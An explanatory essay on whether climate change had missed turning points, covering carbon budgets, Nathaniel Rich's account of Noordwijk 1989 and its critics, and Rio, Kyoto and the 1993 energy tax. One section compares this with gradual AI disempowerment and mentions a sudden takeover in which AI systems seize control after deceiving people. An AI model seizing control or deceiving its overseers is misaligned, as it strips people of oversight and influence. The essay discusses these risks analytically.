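# Missed turning points in climate policy and what they suggest about gradual AI risk

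## Background: a slow problem and the search for the moment it was lost

Human-caused climate change is the warming of the Earth's surface by gases that people release, mainly carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas and from clearing forest. It has built up since the nineteenth century, yet many writers name a period, sometimes a single year, when they believe the world lost its chance to limit it. The American writer Nathaniel Rich, in *Losing Earth*, picks the decade from 1979 to 1989. Grist, an environmental news site, narrows Rich's story to one conference in 1989 and says the chance of binding international action "came and went" with it. Others name Kyoto in 1997 or Copenhagen in 2009.

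Each of these dates rests on a claim about a missed turning point, a moment when, people later say, there was a real choice that would have changed the outcome and nobody took it. Such claims are hard to reconcile with the physics, because the warming in any given year comes from more than a century and a half of emissions, and no single year's emissions caused more than a small fraction of it. So it is not obvious that a problem of this kind can be lost at a particular moment.

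### Why warming follows total emissions

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its assessments of the science, which it has published for governments since 1990, are the standard reference on the physics.

Carbon dioxide accumulates because nature removes it more slowly than people add it. Plants, soils and oceans, which climate scientists call sinks, absorb part of each year's emissions, and the rest adds to what earlier years left in the air. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a plain-language companion to the IPCC's 2021 report by Allan, Arias and colleagues, puts the share that stays in the air at an average of 44% over six decades, and that share hardly changed as emissions grew. According to *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, sinks absorbed 49%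 of emissions over the past decade, so about half still stays in the air. *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), the yearly tally from an international research consortium called the Global Carbon Project, projects that this accumulation will bring the concentration to 427.7 parts per million in 2026, 54% above the pre-industrial level.

Stopping emissions would not undo the warming. Carbon sinks would keep removing carbon dioxide from the air, which would tend to cool the surface. But the oceans, which now hold the surface temperature down by absorbing heat, would absorb less and less of it. These two effects roughly cancel, so the temperature would stay about where it was. The amount of warming therefore depends on the total emitted up to that point, and the timing of those emissions makes little difference.

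The IPCC expresses this as a near-linear rule. Each 1,000 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide (a gigatonne, Gt, is a billion tonnes) warms the surface by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C:

warming from carbon dioxide ≈ 0.45°C × (total emitted in Gt ÷ 1,000)

People emitted about 2,390 Gt of CO₂ between 1850 and 2019, for which the rule gives 1.08°C of warming. The *Summary for Policymakers* of the IPCC's later synthesis report puts human-caused warming up to the decade 2010–2019 at 1.07°C. The closeness of the match is partly luck, because methane and other gases add warming, particles of air pollution reduce it, and on the central estimates the two effects nearly offset each other.

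The Global Carbon Project expects total emissions of 43.3 Gt in 2026, which by the same rule would add about 0.02°C of warming. Natural variability alone can move a single year's global temperature by about 0.25°C in either direction, so the effect of one year's emissions is too small to see by itself.

A single good year also makes little difference. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports a projected 0.4% fall in fossil emissions, largely because the conflict in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz reduced oil use. Total emissions are still projected to reach a record, because peat fires and forest degradation in south-east Asia more than offset the fall. Even if land-use emissions had stayed at their 2025 level, the total would have been about 42.6 Gt instead of 43.3 Gt. Fossil emissions fell much further during the pandemic in 2020, by 5.7%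 according to CSIRO, but the IPCC judges the effect on the climate undetectable. Emissions then started growing again, as they had after the Soviet Union broke up and after the financial crisis.

Unlike a single year of emissions, however, a decision can alter every year that follows. Suppose governments agree on a measure that prevents 1 Gt of emissions in its first year, 2 Gt in its second, 3 Gt in its third and so on. After one year it has avoided less than a thousandth of a degree of warming. After thirty years it has prevented 465 Gt of emissions, or about 0.2°C. These numbers are invented, but whenever a decision's yearly effect keeps growing by a similar amount, its total effect grows roughly with the square of the time elapsed. A slow process can therefore contain a turning point, even though the people present might see nothing happen.

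Because warming depends on total emissions, any temperature limit implies a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit while staying under that limit. For an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, CSIRO estimates a budget of 150 Gt, less than four years of emissions at the 2026 rate. The budget is 510 Gt, or 12 years, for 1.7°C and 1,035 Gt, or 24 years, for 2°C. Anyone who declares the climate lost should therefore state which limit they mean and the probability of staying below it, since 2°C is still possible even though 1.5°C is nearly out of reach.

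The budget also gives a rough measure of how much harder a goal becomes with each year of delay. Allan and colleagues note that delay means deeper and faster cuts later. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero from 43.3 Gt a year, a budget of 1,035 Gt allows the descent to take about 48 years. After ten more years at the present level, the descent can take only about 28 years, because a year at full emissions uses as much of the budget as two years of even decline. After twenty, it must take less than eight. The required cuts steepen throughout, and until the budget runs out there is no point on the curve at which the goal passes from reachable to lost. Deciding how fast is too fast requires a judgement about economies and politics.

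### The moments most often named

The emissions record narrows the search somewhat. By the IPCC's count, 58% of the carbon dioxide that people emitted between 1850 and 2019 came before 1990, spread over 140 years. The other 42%, about 1,000 Gt, came in the thirty years from 1990, with 17% of the total in the last ten. Average emissions rose from 10 Gt a year in the first period to 33 Gt a year in the second. The years around 1990 are therefore a sensible place to look for a decision that could have reduced emissions, though more than half of the total had already been emitted by then.

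Most of the dates on the usual list belong to the history of one treaty, the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (the UN climate convention). It is the agreement under which governments negotiate on climate and later adopted the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement.

| Moment | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1979 | The lobbyist Rafe Pomerance and the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald organise briefings on warming for officials in Washington |
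| 1988 | The NASA scientist James Hansen tells a US Senate committee that warming has begun; the IPCC comes into being |
| 1989, Noordwijk | Ministers meeting in the Netherlands fail to agree on a commitment to freeze carbon emissions |
| 1992, Rio de Janeiro | Governments sign the UN climate convention, which sets no binding limits on emissions |
| 1997, Kyoto | Governments agree on a protocol with binding targets for industrialised countries |
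| 2001, US withdrawal | President George W. Bush rejects the Kyoto Protocol |
| 2009, Copenhagen | A summit that many hoped would produce a successor to Kyoto ends with a political accord and no binding treaty |

The seven entries differ in kind. In 1979 and 1988 scientists and campaigners were explaining a problem to politicians, and there was no treaty to accept or refuse. At Noordwijk there was a proposal, which the United States scuttled, according to the public-health blog The Pump Handle. Rio and Kyoto both produced agreements, and they appear on such lists because critics think those agreements were too weak. The 2001 entry is the clearest case of a single decision by one government.

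At these conferences ministers argued over whether to freeze emissions or cut them by some percentage. Under a freeze, the total amount emitted still grows by the same amount every year, and the temperature keeps climbing at a steady pace. Warming stops only at net zero, when people remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit. So even if Noordwijk had fully succeeded, it would have been a first step, and its value would have depended on the steps that followed.

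### Gradual AI failure

In a gradual AI failure, humans lose control or influence to artificial intelligence through many small steps, with no single decisive event. A company lets software choose its suppliers, then its staff, then its investments, because competitors who do so are cheaper and faster. Governments and households do much the same for similar reasons. By the end, people may still vote, own things and give instructions, but doing so no longer has much effect on what happens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this can happen without any AI system seeking power or conspiring with others. In a sudden takeover, by contrast, AI systems seize control abruptly, perhaps after a jump in ability or a period of deception, so there is at least in principle a last moment when somebody could have intervened.

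Gradual AI risk resembles climate change in having no single moment when the outcome is decided. Each step is small and has a defensible reason behind it. Refusing any one of them would change almost nothing, just as one year without emissions would lower the temperature by a fiftieth of a degree. If the process did end badly, historians would presumably look for the year it went wrong, and they would probably find several candidates. People who worry about it now have to find a decision point, meaning a moment when identifiable people could choose between courses that lead to lastingly different outcomes. There may be none, or there may be many minor ones. So far the two problems are similar only in structure, because tonnes of carbon dioxide add up by a known rule and nobody has an equivalent rule for decisions delegated to AI.

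### Three questions about any supposed turning point

Anyone who calls a moment a missed turning point is making three separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

A real choice requires identifiable people with the authority to make it and an alternative they could have adopted, given their voters, allies and opponents. It was physically possible for humanity to stop burning coal in 1990, but no government had that option. A proposal that existed on paper doesn't count either if its rejection was certain before the meeting opened.

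The accumulation rule can partly answer whether a different decision at Noordwijk in 1989 would have mattered, because it converts any path of emissions into degrees of warming. Had all emissions ceased at the end of 1989, the world would have avoided the roughly 1,000 Gt emitted over the next thirty years, and with them about 0.45°C of warming by 2019. No decision at Noordwijk could have avoided more warming than that by 2019, and a freeze on emissions would have avoided far less. But the rule can't predict the path emissions would have taken. Whether a signature in 1989 would have changed what power stations burned in 2005 depends on compliance, later governments, the price of alternatives and countries that were not party to the deal.

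Hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known, makes it hard to judge whether people could have recognized a turning point at the time. A minister might have understood that carbon dioxide warms the planet and still have had no reason to think that this conference, rather than the next, was the one that counted. Nor could governments have relied on temperature records to discover the mistake in time. The IPCC estimates that, even between scenarios with very different emissions, a difference in temperature trends takes around 20 years to emerge from natural variability. If governments had begun steep cuts in 1990, they would have waited until about 2010 to see the effect on temperatures, and longer if the cuts had been milder.

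## How 1979–1989 came to be called the lost decade

The best-known claim that the world missed its chance comes from an article by Rich that filled a whole issue of the *New York Times Magazine* in August 2018. The Canary described the cover as a black page with one line of white type, "Thirty years ago, we could have saved the planet." The article covers the years from 1979 to 1989 in about 30,000 words and draws on eighteen months of reporting and well over a hundred interviews. Rich turned it into a book the following year.

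*Losing Earth* follows two Americans. Rafe Pomerance, a lobbyist for Friends of the Earth, comes across a paragraph about the atmosphere in a government report on coal in the spring of 1979, and spends the next ten years trying to get officials to act on it. James Hansen, a NASA scientist, becomes the public voice of the science. By 1988 they have put warming on the front pages, and by 1989 governments are talking about a treaty. The story ends that November at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, where the American delegation blocks a commitment to freeze emissions.

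Rich's argument has four premises. Scientists had settled the main questions about warming by 1979. The obstacles that people now blame, an oil industry that pays for doubt and a Republican Party hostile to climate science, had not yet formed. The major powers nearly endorsed a binding treaty to address the problem. That treaty would have kept warming below 1.5°C. Rich concludes that almost nothing stood in the way "except ourselves", by which he means a general human reluctance to give up present comfort for the sake of people not yet born.

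That conclusion is reached by elimination, since if people had the knowledge and the remedy, and nobody opposed them, only human nature is left to blame. It therefore depends heavily on the claim that there was no opponent. The remedy and the lack of opposition must also have existed at the same time, because a lack of opposition in 1980 is of little use if the remedy and the opposition both arrived in 1988. Gavin (2018) remarked in *Musing about Losing Earth*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, that the idea of a missed opportunity would probably have been uncontroversial by itself; the quarrel started over the blame on human nature.

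### Noordwijk, November 1989

In the summer of 1988, a few days after Hansen told the Senate that warming had begun, a conference in Toronto recommended that countries cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005. Rich reports that members of Congress had introduced 32 climate bills by the end of the year. George H.W. Bush promised during his presidential campaign to fight the greenhouse effect. Ten days after his inauguration, his secretary of state, James Baker, told an early session of the IPCC that the world probably could not safely wait until every uncertainty was resolved.

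John Sununu, Bush's chief of staff, then visited Baker and told him to leave the subject alone. Sununu, a former governor of New Hampshire with a doctorate in mechanical engineering from MIT, distrusted scientists who predicted disaster and asked for limits on growth. He supported some environmental regulation and had signed the country's first acid-rain law. But he had a simple climate model installed on his computer, studied it, and decided that Hansen's models were too crude to justify national policy.

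In the spring of 1989 William Reilly, head of the Environmental Protection Agency, proposed that Bush use an IPCC meeting in Geneva to call for a global treaty. Sununu refused and ordered the American delegates to make no commitments. Somebody leaked the argument, and in the same weeks the press learned that the White House budget office had rewritten Hansen's testimony to Congress. Embarrassed, Sununu signed a telegram to Geneva supporting preparations for formal treaty negotiations. So from May 1989 the United States officially favoured negotiating a treaty, though it had not accepted any emissions target. When Reilly tried to persuade Bush in person, the president told him to work it out with Sununu and Baker.

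Ministers from more than 60 countries met at Noordwijk on 6 and 7 November. The Dutch environment minister, who hosted the meeting, proposed freezing greenhouse-gas emissions at 1990 levels by 2000. Pomerance and three other activists came uninvited to press for the stronger Toronto target. Sununu did not trust Reilly to negotiate alone, so he had sent the president's science adviser, Allan Bromley, with him.

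The ministers held the last negotiation behind closed doors, from the morning until after midnight. According to Rich, most delegates had come ready to sign the Dutch proposal. At Sununu's urging, Bromley forced them to drop the commitment, and Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union acquiesced. In Rich's telling, the final statement recorded only that "many" nations supported stabilising emissions, without naming the nations or the level.

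The ministers agreed to more than this. In the *Noordwijk Declaration on Atmospheric Pollution and Climatic Change* (1989), as circulated by the United Nations, all the industrialised nations agree that they should stabilise their carbon dioxide emissions as soon as possible. The word "many" refers to those that thought they should do so by 2000 at the latest, as a first step. Rich is right that the text sets no level for emissions. The ministers left that to the IPCC and to a world climate conference planned for November 1990. They also urged industrialised countries to help the IPCC study whether targets such as Toronto's 20% were feasible.

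Michelle Nijhuis, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, describes the outcome as a vague call to bring emissions to a level "consistent with the natural capacity of the planet". Those words come from another paragraph, about the long term. There the ministers, who had just failed to agree on a date for freezing emissions, noted that by some estimates the world might have to cut emissions by more than half to keep greenhouse gases within tolerable limits.

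Each government could emphasise the part of the agreement it preferred. The White House's *Statement on the Ministerial Conference on Atmospheric Pollution and Climate Change* (1989) announced that Bush had agreed to stabilisation "as soon as possible" but gave no deadline. A week later, a member of the British Parliament asked how much the agreement would reduce British emissions. According to Hansard (1989), the official record of debates, the minister gave no figure and said that the 1990 conference would consider the details.

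The people at Noordwijk also disagreed about what had happened. Daniel Becker of the Sierra Club, one of Pomerance's companions, called the conference a failure, and Greenpeace called it a disaster. Reilly pointed out that the United States had for the first time formally endorsed the idea of limiting emissions, although Rich presents this as Reilly dutifully defending a policy he disliked. Pomerance told a reporter there were "some good building blocks". He was thinking of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which governments had been able to tighten after a weak start.

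### How close is "several signatures"?

Rich writes in his prologue that the major powers "came within several signatures" of endorsing a binding global framework to reduce emissions. A few paragraphs later, he writes that the delegates went to Noordwijk "with the goal of establishing a global summit meeting" about a year afterwards. In the Noordwijk chapter, he reports that some of them hoped a success would encourage the IPCC to reach a decision about a treaty sooner. These are three different goals, and only the prologue makes it sound as if the treaty itself was what the delegates failed to get.

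The declaration supports the more modest descriptions. Nothing in it is legally binding. The ministers sent it to the IPCC for further consideration and expected treaty negotiations to begin only after the IPCC had adopted its interim report in 1990. If Bromley had kept quiet, the ministers would have issued a political statement with an emissions level and a common deadline, but governments would still have had to negotiate, ratify and carry out a treaty.

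Counting signatures also gives Kiribati, whose delegate appears in the story, the same weight as the United States. A report that Pomerance had commissioned, published in September 1989, found that the United States produced nearly a quarter of the world's carbon emissions. Without the signatures of the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and Britain, an agreement would lose most of its effect.

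The Americans removed the emissions level and the unanimous deadline at Noordwijk, but left the timetable for a treaty. The ministers asked for a convention by 1991 if possible and no later than 1992, and governments met the 1992 date at Rio. The same president refused specific cuts on both occasions, and a reluctant signature in 1989 would not have changed his mind. One could still argue that the missing number at Noordwijk led to the missing number at Rio, and people did worry at the time that the failure would lower expectations at the IPCC's next policy meeting in Edinburgh.

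If there was a moment in 1989 when identifiable people could have chosen differently, it was probably in the White House that spring, when Reilly put forward a concrete proposal and Bush left the matter to subordinates who disagreed. That decision has no specific date, and no photographers were there to record it.

Rich asked Sununu whether he held himself responsible for killing the best chance of an effective treaty. "It couldn't have happened," Sununu told him, because the leaders of the time all wanted to appear to support the policy without making hard commitments that would cost their countries serious resources. If that is true, an effective treaty was never a real option.

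Sununu has an obvious interest in giving this answer, but some evidence supports it. The British minister could not name any reduction, and Rich concedes that some of the countries that pushed hardest for climate policy later failed to honour their own commitments. But Sweden's parliament had already announced a national strategy to hold emissions at their 1988 level, and a German parliamentary commission had recommended a 30% cut. The answer also fits badly with Sununu's position in 1989, when he opposed a treaty because it would bind the country and impose economic costs of unknown size. If he had thought everyone was pretending, he would have had little reason to spend months keeping a number out of the text.

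In an interview for the Sierra Club's *Why We Didn't Act on Climate When We Had the Chance*, Rich also describes talking to the man who had run the environmental office of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association. In Rich's summary, it was clear by 1989 that some kind of regulation was inevitable. The oil industry, which had the most to lose, apparently took the threat of regulation seriously. This suggests that some sort of climate policy was a real possibility in 1989, but not that a treaty was only a few signatures short.

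### When the opposition began

The other disputed premise is that nobody was yet organising against climate policy. In the magazine, Rich writes that the industry's coordinated efforts to confuse the public began at the end of 1989, and that until then companies such as Exxon and Shell had made good-faith efforts to understand the problem. Most of the evidence against this account is in his own epilogue. The table below lists his dates in order, along with two earlier ones from Nijhuis's review.

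| Date | What the industry did |
|---|---|
| 1979–80 | Henry Shaw, a research manager at Exxon, recommends "a very aggressive defensive program" because legislation is likely; Exxon sets up climate research at $600,000 a year |
| 1980 | API is already playing down the dangers, according to the Stanford researcher Ben Franta |
| 1988, six weeks after Hansen's testimony | Duane LeVine, a manager at Exxon, urges the company to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions"; an international oil-industry group that he chairs adopts the same position |
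| From late 1988 | API briefs the heads of the largest oil companies, sets aside about $100,000 and starts a lobby called the Global Climate Coalition |
| October 1989 | Scientists allied with the Coalition begin to appear in the national press as doubters |
| November 1989 | Ministers meet at Noordwijk |
| 1993 | API puts $1.8 million into a Coalition campaign against President Clinton's energy tax |
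| Around 1997 | The Coalition spends $13 million on one advertising campaign against the Kyoto Protocol |

Both sides can find support in these dates, largely because the two sides mean different things by opposition. Rich is about right if it means a large public campaign of denial. API's first budget was less than a hundredth of what the Coalition later spent on a single set of advertisements, and in 1988 a spokesman for the National Coal Association conceded that the greenhouse effect was already here. But if opposition includes deciding to resist regulation by stressing doubt, it began no later than the summer of 1988. In Bookforum's *Wonk Quixote*, Roy Scranton quotes the sociologist Robert Brulle, who complained that Rich relied on the companies' official statements and neglected their political activity.

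The order of events fits Rich's account poorly. He calls the Toronto target the first proposed at a major international conference, and LeVine wrote his paper within about six weeks of it. The press campaign was running a month before Noordwijk. So a proposed target existed without organised opposition for only a few weeks in 1988, or a little over a year if only public campaigning counts, rather than for a decade.

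For most of the 1980s the industry had no proposal to fight. Shaw took part in a meeting at a Florida hotel in October 1980, where about two dozen experts were supposed to help draft climate legislation. He agreed that the world would have to leave fossil fuels, provided that the transition was "very orderly". By the third day the group had given up on solutions and was arguing over whether changes in the climate would "highly likely" or "almost surely" occur. Rich regards this as evidence for his thesis, since the meeting failed with no organised opposition present. But the experts hesitated because they expected opposition. The United States, China and the Soviet Union were all expanding coal production, President Carter planned to invest $80 billion in synthetic fuels, and one economist present warned of "some major fights in this country". Nijhuis argues that no substantive proposal ever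 tested the industry's willingness to cooperate, and that conditions looked favourable "only because success was still so very far away". The same could be true of any political problem at an early stage, when there is no specific policy to oppose.

The argument about the Republican Party is harder to settle by dates. Rich can name Republican senators who called for urgent action, and in April 1989 a bipartisan group of 24 senators asked Bush to cut American emissions without waiting for the IPCC. But only five of the 18 co-sponsors of the main climate bill of 1988 were Republicans, and Nijhuis judges that most prominent members of the party were either uninterested or opposed. Robinson Meyer of *The Atlantic* objected that Rich repeatedly describes the Reagan administration going out of its way to obstruct climate science and policy, yet clears the party of blame. In the book's introduction,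 Rich calls the spring of 1979 "something close to a blank slate". *The Inescapable Politics of Climate Change*, a review in *The Nation*, finds this a curious description of a year when inflation was spiralling and a right-wing movement was about to take power.

Rich's own account of Noordwijk counts against him here. In it, a Republican White House did the blocking, and Sununu's suspicion of the greenhouse effect went back to 1975, well before Exxon had a strategy of spreading doubt. Rich offers no evidence that oil companies directed Sununu or Bromley. Roger Albin, commenting under Gavin's post, suggested that the industry had no need to lobby hard with friends like Sununu in power. The disputed start date of the industry's campaign may therefore matter less to the events of November 1989 than both sides suppose.

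Rich has answered his critics mostly by narrowing his claim. In Nieman Storyboard's 2018 *A conversation with Nathaniel Rich on "Losing Earth"*, he said that he did not discount the industry or Republican denial, but that people overlooked why action is so hard even without them. In the 2019 Sierra Club interview he went further and called the industry's and the party's efforts the main reason for the paralysis from 1989 onwards. He still maintained that neither obstacle was present during the 1980s, and added that even if every oil executive were jailed, the economy would still have to be transformed.

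Scranton complained that the book was substantially the same as the article, but the opening did change in several passages that critics had challenged. The *Introduction* that Macmillan posted replaces the oil companies' "good-faith efforts" with "serious efforts" and drops the flat statement that the Republican Party cannot be blamed. It also changes the imagined scenario from the world adopting the emissions proposal to the United States endorsing it. It keeps the phrase "several signatures".

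### Human nature, capitalism or the United States

Some critics accepted that the late 1980s mattered but disputed the reason for the failure. Klein (2018), in *Capitalism Killed Our Climate Momentum, Not "Human Nature"*, called Rich's thesis "spectacularly wrong". She agreed that the period had looked like the best chance for action, but blamed the failure on "historical bad timing": governments began to get serious about fossil fuels just as the movement for deregulation and free markets reached its height. She had made the same argument in a 2014 essay, which Daily Kos' *Open thread for night owls* carries.

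If Klein is right, the second premise fails mainly because a free-market political programme stood in the way and was growing stronger when the remedy appeared. Oil-company memos had little to do with it. But Margaret Thatcher, the leading free-market politician in Europe, supported the Montreal Protocol and warned the Royal Society about global warming in 1988, and one of the four governments that held out at Noordwijk was the communist Soviet Union. Klein can reply that Thatcher's government sided with Bromley on a numerical target. Even so, free-market ideology can hardly be the whole explanation.

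In The Nation's *What the 'New York Times' Climate Blockbuster Missed*, Kate Aronoff gives a simpler reason why governments could agree on ozone and not on carbon: the economy ran on fossil fuels, not on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. This obstacle was already fully in place in 1979, before Reagan took office and before the industry's campaign began.

Aronoff's main complaint is that Rich presents an American failure as a human one. Alyssa Battistoni makes the same objection in Jacobin's *How Not to Talk About Climate Change*, arguing that a small group of scientists and policymakers, all based in the United States, is made to represent all of humanity. Noordwijk is good evidence for this objection, because most of the delegations arrived ready to accept a limit on emissions. That is hard to explain if people are by nature too short-sighted to accept one. Albin asked under Gavin's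 post whether Americans were "uniquely cognitively impaired".

In Rich's defence, short-sightedness might explain why governments miss targets, even if it cannot explain why one government refused to set them. A minister can easily agree to a target ten years away, but raising the price of petrol to meet it is harder. Klein is also slightly unfair in her choice of quotation. The sentence she attacks, that human beings are incapable of sacrificing present convenience for future generations, is Rich's summary of what some economists and philosophers believed in the late 1970s, though he goes on to agree with most of it. A writer on the blog Angry Bear criticised both of them, arguing that "human nature" could explain any outcome and so explains nothing, since the people who did want to act were human as well, and that Klein's answer, capitalism, was similarly vague.

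Undark's *What The New York Times Magazine Got Right, and Wrong* notes another gap in Rich's American-focused account, which does not consider how a stronger agreement might have altered fossil fuel use in China or India. The ministers at Noordwijk applied the promise of stabilisation only to industrialised nations. Developing countries were to "endeavour to meet", within their means, targets that had not yet been set.

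### What the story form contributed

Rich told Nieman Storyboard that he began in 1979 because the science was set by then and the politics were wide open. His article contains several earlier possible starting points. The geophysicist Gordon MacDonald, who briefed officials alongside Pomerance, had first studied the problem as an adviser to President Kennedy in 1961. President Johnson mentioned it to Congress in 1965, and the CIA wrote a classified report in 1974. Pomerance's own involvement did begin in 1979. Rich described the book to the Sierra Club as essentially a story of the birth of climate activism, and 1979 is a sensible place to start that story, but this does not show that the chance to limit warming opened in the same year.

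Rich's choice of protagonists affects what a reader can see. He kept the story within the period and refused to interrupt it with warnings that the oil industry would later destroy what Pomerance was working for. He said that the industry took up more of his research time than anything else he left out. This is good narrative discipline, but it weakens the argument. Pomerance could not read Exxon's internal papers, so a reader who follows him through 1988 and 1989 does not learn of LeVine's memo until the epilogue, after the conference has failed. Success looks possible partly because the story keeps to the view of Pomerance, who did not know who was preparing to block it. The reviewer in The Nation thought Sununu seemed to come out of nowhere.

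Noordwijk makes an excellent last scene, with a closed door, activists in the corridor and a negotiation that runs past midnight. Rich even shows Pomerance asking the delegate from Kiribati almost the same question he had put to MacDonald ten years before, whether he would tell other people what he had just told Pomerance. But the diplomacy did not end there. The IPCC's policy group was due to meet in Edinburgh two months later, and Pomerance expected to go home and start again. On the second day of the conference, before the ministers began their final negotiation, he was already worried that a treaty delayed until 1990 or 1991 would come too late, so by his own reckoning the chance was fading before Bromley blocked anything.

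Other readers of the same story have emphasised different moments. The interviewer at Nieman Storyboard saw the Florida meeting of October 1980 as the heart of it. Pacific Standard's *Two New Accounts of How Corporations (and Conservatives) Have Thwarted Action* highlights Reagan's election a month later, after which Pomerance wondered whether the beginning had really been the end. The Claremont Review of Books places the low point in 1983, when the National Academy of Sciences published a cautious report on climate. Each is a plausible point at which things went wrong, and Rich's facts are not enough to choose between them.

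The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway had already written about much of this history in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). Rich said that keeping to 1979–1989 freed him from telling a similar story. Scranton points out that their account of climate politics also starts with a scientific assessment from 1979, continues to the Academy's 1983 report and treats Hansen's 1988 testimony as a turning point. The two accounts cover nearly the same period and many of the same meetings. But Oreskes and Conway were looking for people who used scientific uncertainty for political ends, and they found them at work well before 1989. They describe the decade as already a contest, though one side was slow to realize it had an opponent.

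## Rio, Kyoto, Copenhagen and other moments named as lost chances

After Noordwijk, governments opened formal treaty negotiations early in 1991 and signed the UN climate convention at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Writers who don't place the lost chance in the 1980s usually place it at Rio or at a decision made by governments or the US Congress in the next eighteen years.

### Rio, 1992

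Members of the convention promise to report their emissions and adopt policies to limit them, with the long-term goal of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. The treaty is vague about emissions targets, which had divided the ministers at Noordwijk. Industrialised countries accept the "aim" of returning to their 1990 emissions but are not obliged to do so.

The European Community wanted a stronger text, with a binding commitment to hold carbon dioxide emissions at their 1990 level by 2000. President Bush refused, and his officials signaled that he might skip the summit if the treaty contained one. The Europeans gave way in the last weeks of negotiation. They could have signed a treaty with targets without the United States, but they evidently preferred a weaker one that included the largest emitter. The US Senate approved the result within four months. A treaty with a binding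 limit would have needed the same two-thirds majority, 67 votes if every senator was present, and it is doubtful that it would have won them.

The recent documentary *The White House Effect*, directed by Bonni Cohen, Pedro Kos and Jon Shenk, treats the Bush presidency as the decisive period. It is made entirely from archive footage and takes its title from Bush's campaign promise to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". The Redford Center's *White House Effect* page says the world was "poised to stop global warming" and the chance was "not just squandered but deliberately undermined". Sloan Science & Film's interview *Pedro Kos on THE WHITE HOUSE EFFECT* attributes the failure to ideology and industry influence, which broke up a consensus that had once crossed party lines. In Filmmaker Magazine's *Global Warming 'Knows No Ideology, No Political Boundaries'*, the interviewer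 writes more cautiously that the country "arguably could have turned the page".

"Poised to stop global warming" is too strong. The most that any large group of governments proposed in those years was a freeze on emissions, under which the temperature keeps rising. A critic at Next Best Picture (2025) accepted that the moment looked pivotal but found no "cogent explanation" in the film of why the country missed it. The film's reliance on archival footage may be partly responsible. Footage can show what Bush promised and what his officials did next, but it can't show what would have happened if something had been different, and the claim that the world lost its chance depends on that too.

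### The energy tax of 1993

Bill Clinton took office in January 1993 with Democratic majorities in both houses of Congress. In February he proposed a tax on the heat content of fuels, known as the BTU tax after the British thermal unit. He wanted it mainly to reduce the budget deficit, though his vice-president, Al Gore, also valued it as a climate measure. The House passed it in May as part of the budget, by 219 votes to 213. The Senate finance committee could not approve it without the vote of David Boren, a Democrat from the oil state of Oklahoma, and he refused to support it. Congress instead raised the tax on motor fuel by 4.3 cents a gallon.

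The 1993 tax was a written proposal that the president wanted and one house had voted for, and one identifiable senator's vote could have moved it forward. By those standards it was a more real choice than Noordwijk, yet it gets far less attention than the summits. The argument that suits it best comes from the activist Bill McKibben, who wrote in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* in 2013 that a small price on carbon would no longer achieve what it could have "a decade or two ago". Two decades earlier was 1993, though McKibben does not mention the tax.

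As climate policy, the tax was crude. It taxed oil at more than twice the rate for coal, although coal releases more carbon dioxide for the same heat, and it covered nuclear and hydroelectric power. Its value would have depended on later Congresses raising and reforming it, but the Republicans who won both houses in 1994 would more likely have tried to repeal it.

### The Senate's 95–0 vote and Kyoto, 1997

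In 1995 the members of the climate convention agreed to negotiate targets for industrialised countries only, because developing countries had contributed much less to past emissions and had far lower incomes. The US Senate responded in July 1997, five months before the final talks in Kyoto, by voting 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. Under the resolution, the United States should not sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set limits for industrialised countries without also setting them for developing countries in the same period.

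At Kyoto, industrialised countries agreed to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels during 2008–2012, with a 7% cut for the United States. Developing countries took on no targets. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it.

Al Jazeera's *الأرض في خطر.. لماذا تجاهل السياسيون تحذيرات علماء ناسا قبل 50 عاما؟* ("Earth in danger: why did politicians ignore NASA scientists' warnings 50 years ago?"), a 2026 article about a documentary on the channel, treats the Senate vote as the point at which the oil lobby succeeded. It attributes the resolution to campaigns by oil companies and groups such as the Cato Institute, and claims that the resolution bound the US government. The lobby did campaign hard, but the resolution had no legal force, and the 95 senators who voted for it included some who wanted a climate treaty. One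 of them, John Kerry, regarded it as a negotiating position. Byrd had reason to support it without any pressure from oil companies, because his state, West Virginia, depended on coal.

A better decision is also hard to identify. Clinton could have sent the protocol to the Senate, where it would have lost. His negotiators could have held out for limits on China and India, but both countries refused them and the 1995 agreement had ruled them out. No text on offer would have satisfied both 67 senators and the developing countries. If the United States had a chance to choose differently, it was probably in 1995, when it accepted terms that its own Senate would not support.

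### The American withdrawal, 2001

In March 2001 President George W. Bush announced that he opposed the protocol, for much the same reasons as the Senate. President Clinton had already left the treaty unratified for more than two years, though Bush's critics have treated the announcement as the moment the United States abandoned the effort. Steve Rayner, who directed an institute on science and society at Oxford, said in a 2007 lecture that Clinton had left the body of Kyoto on a trolley in the White House basement and Bush had merely ordered the burial, according to a blogger's notes, *Radically rethinking climate policy* (2007). The notes come with a warning that they may contain errors.

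That makes Bush's withdrawal from Kyoto less decisive for ratification, but he could have stayed in the talks and tried to change the terms. In the same month he dropped a campaign promise to seek limits on carbon dioxide from power stations. Those limits would have required an ordinary law instead of a treaty, so he would not have needed two-thirds of the Senate. The dropped promise is therefore a better case than Kyoto for holding Bush responsible for a lost chance.

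### Kyoto as the wrong turn

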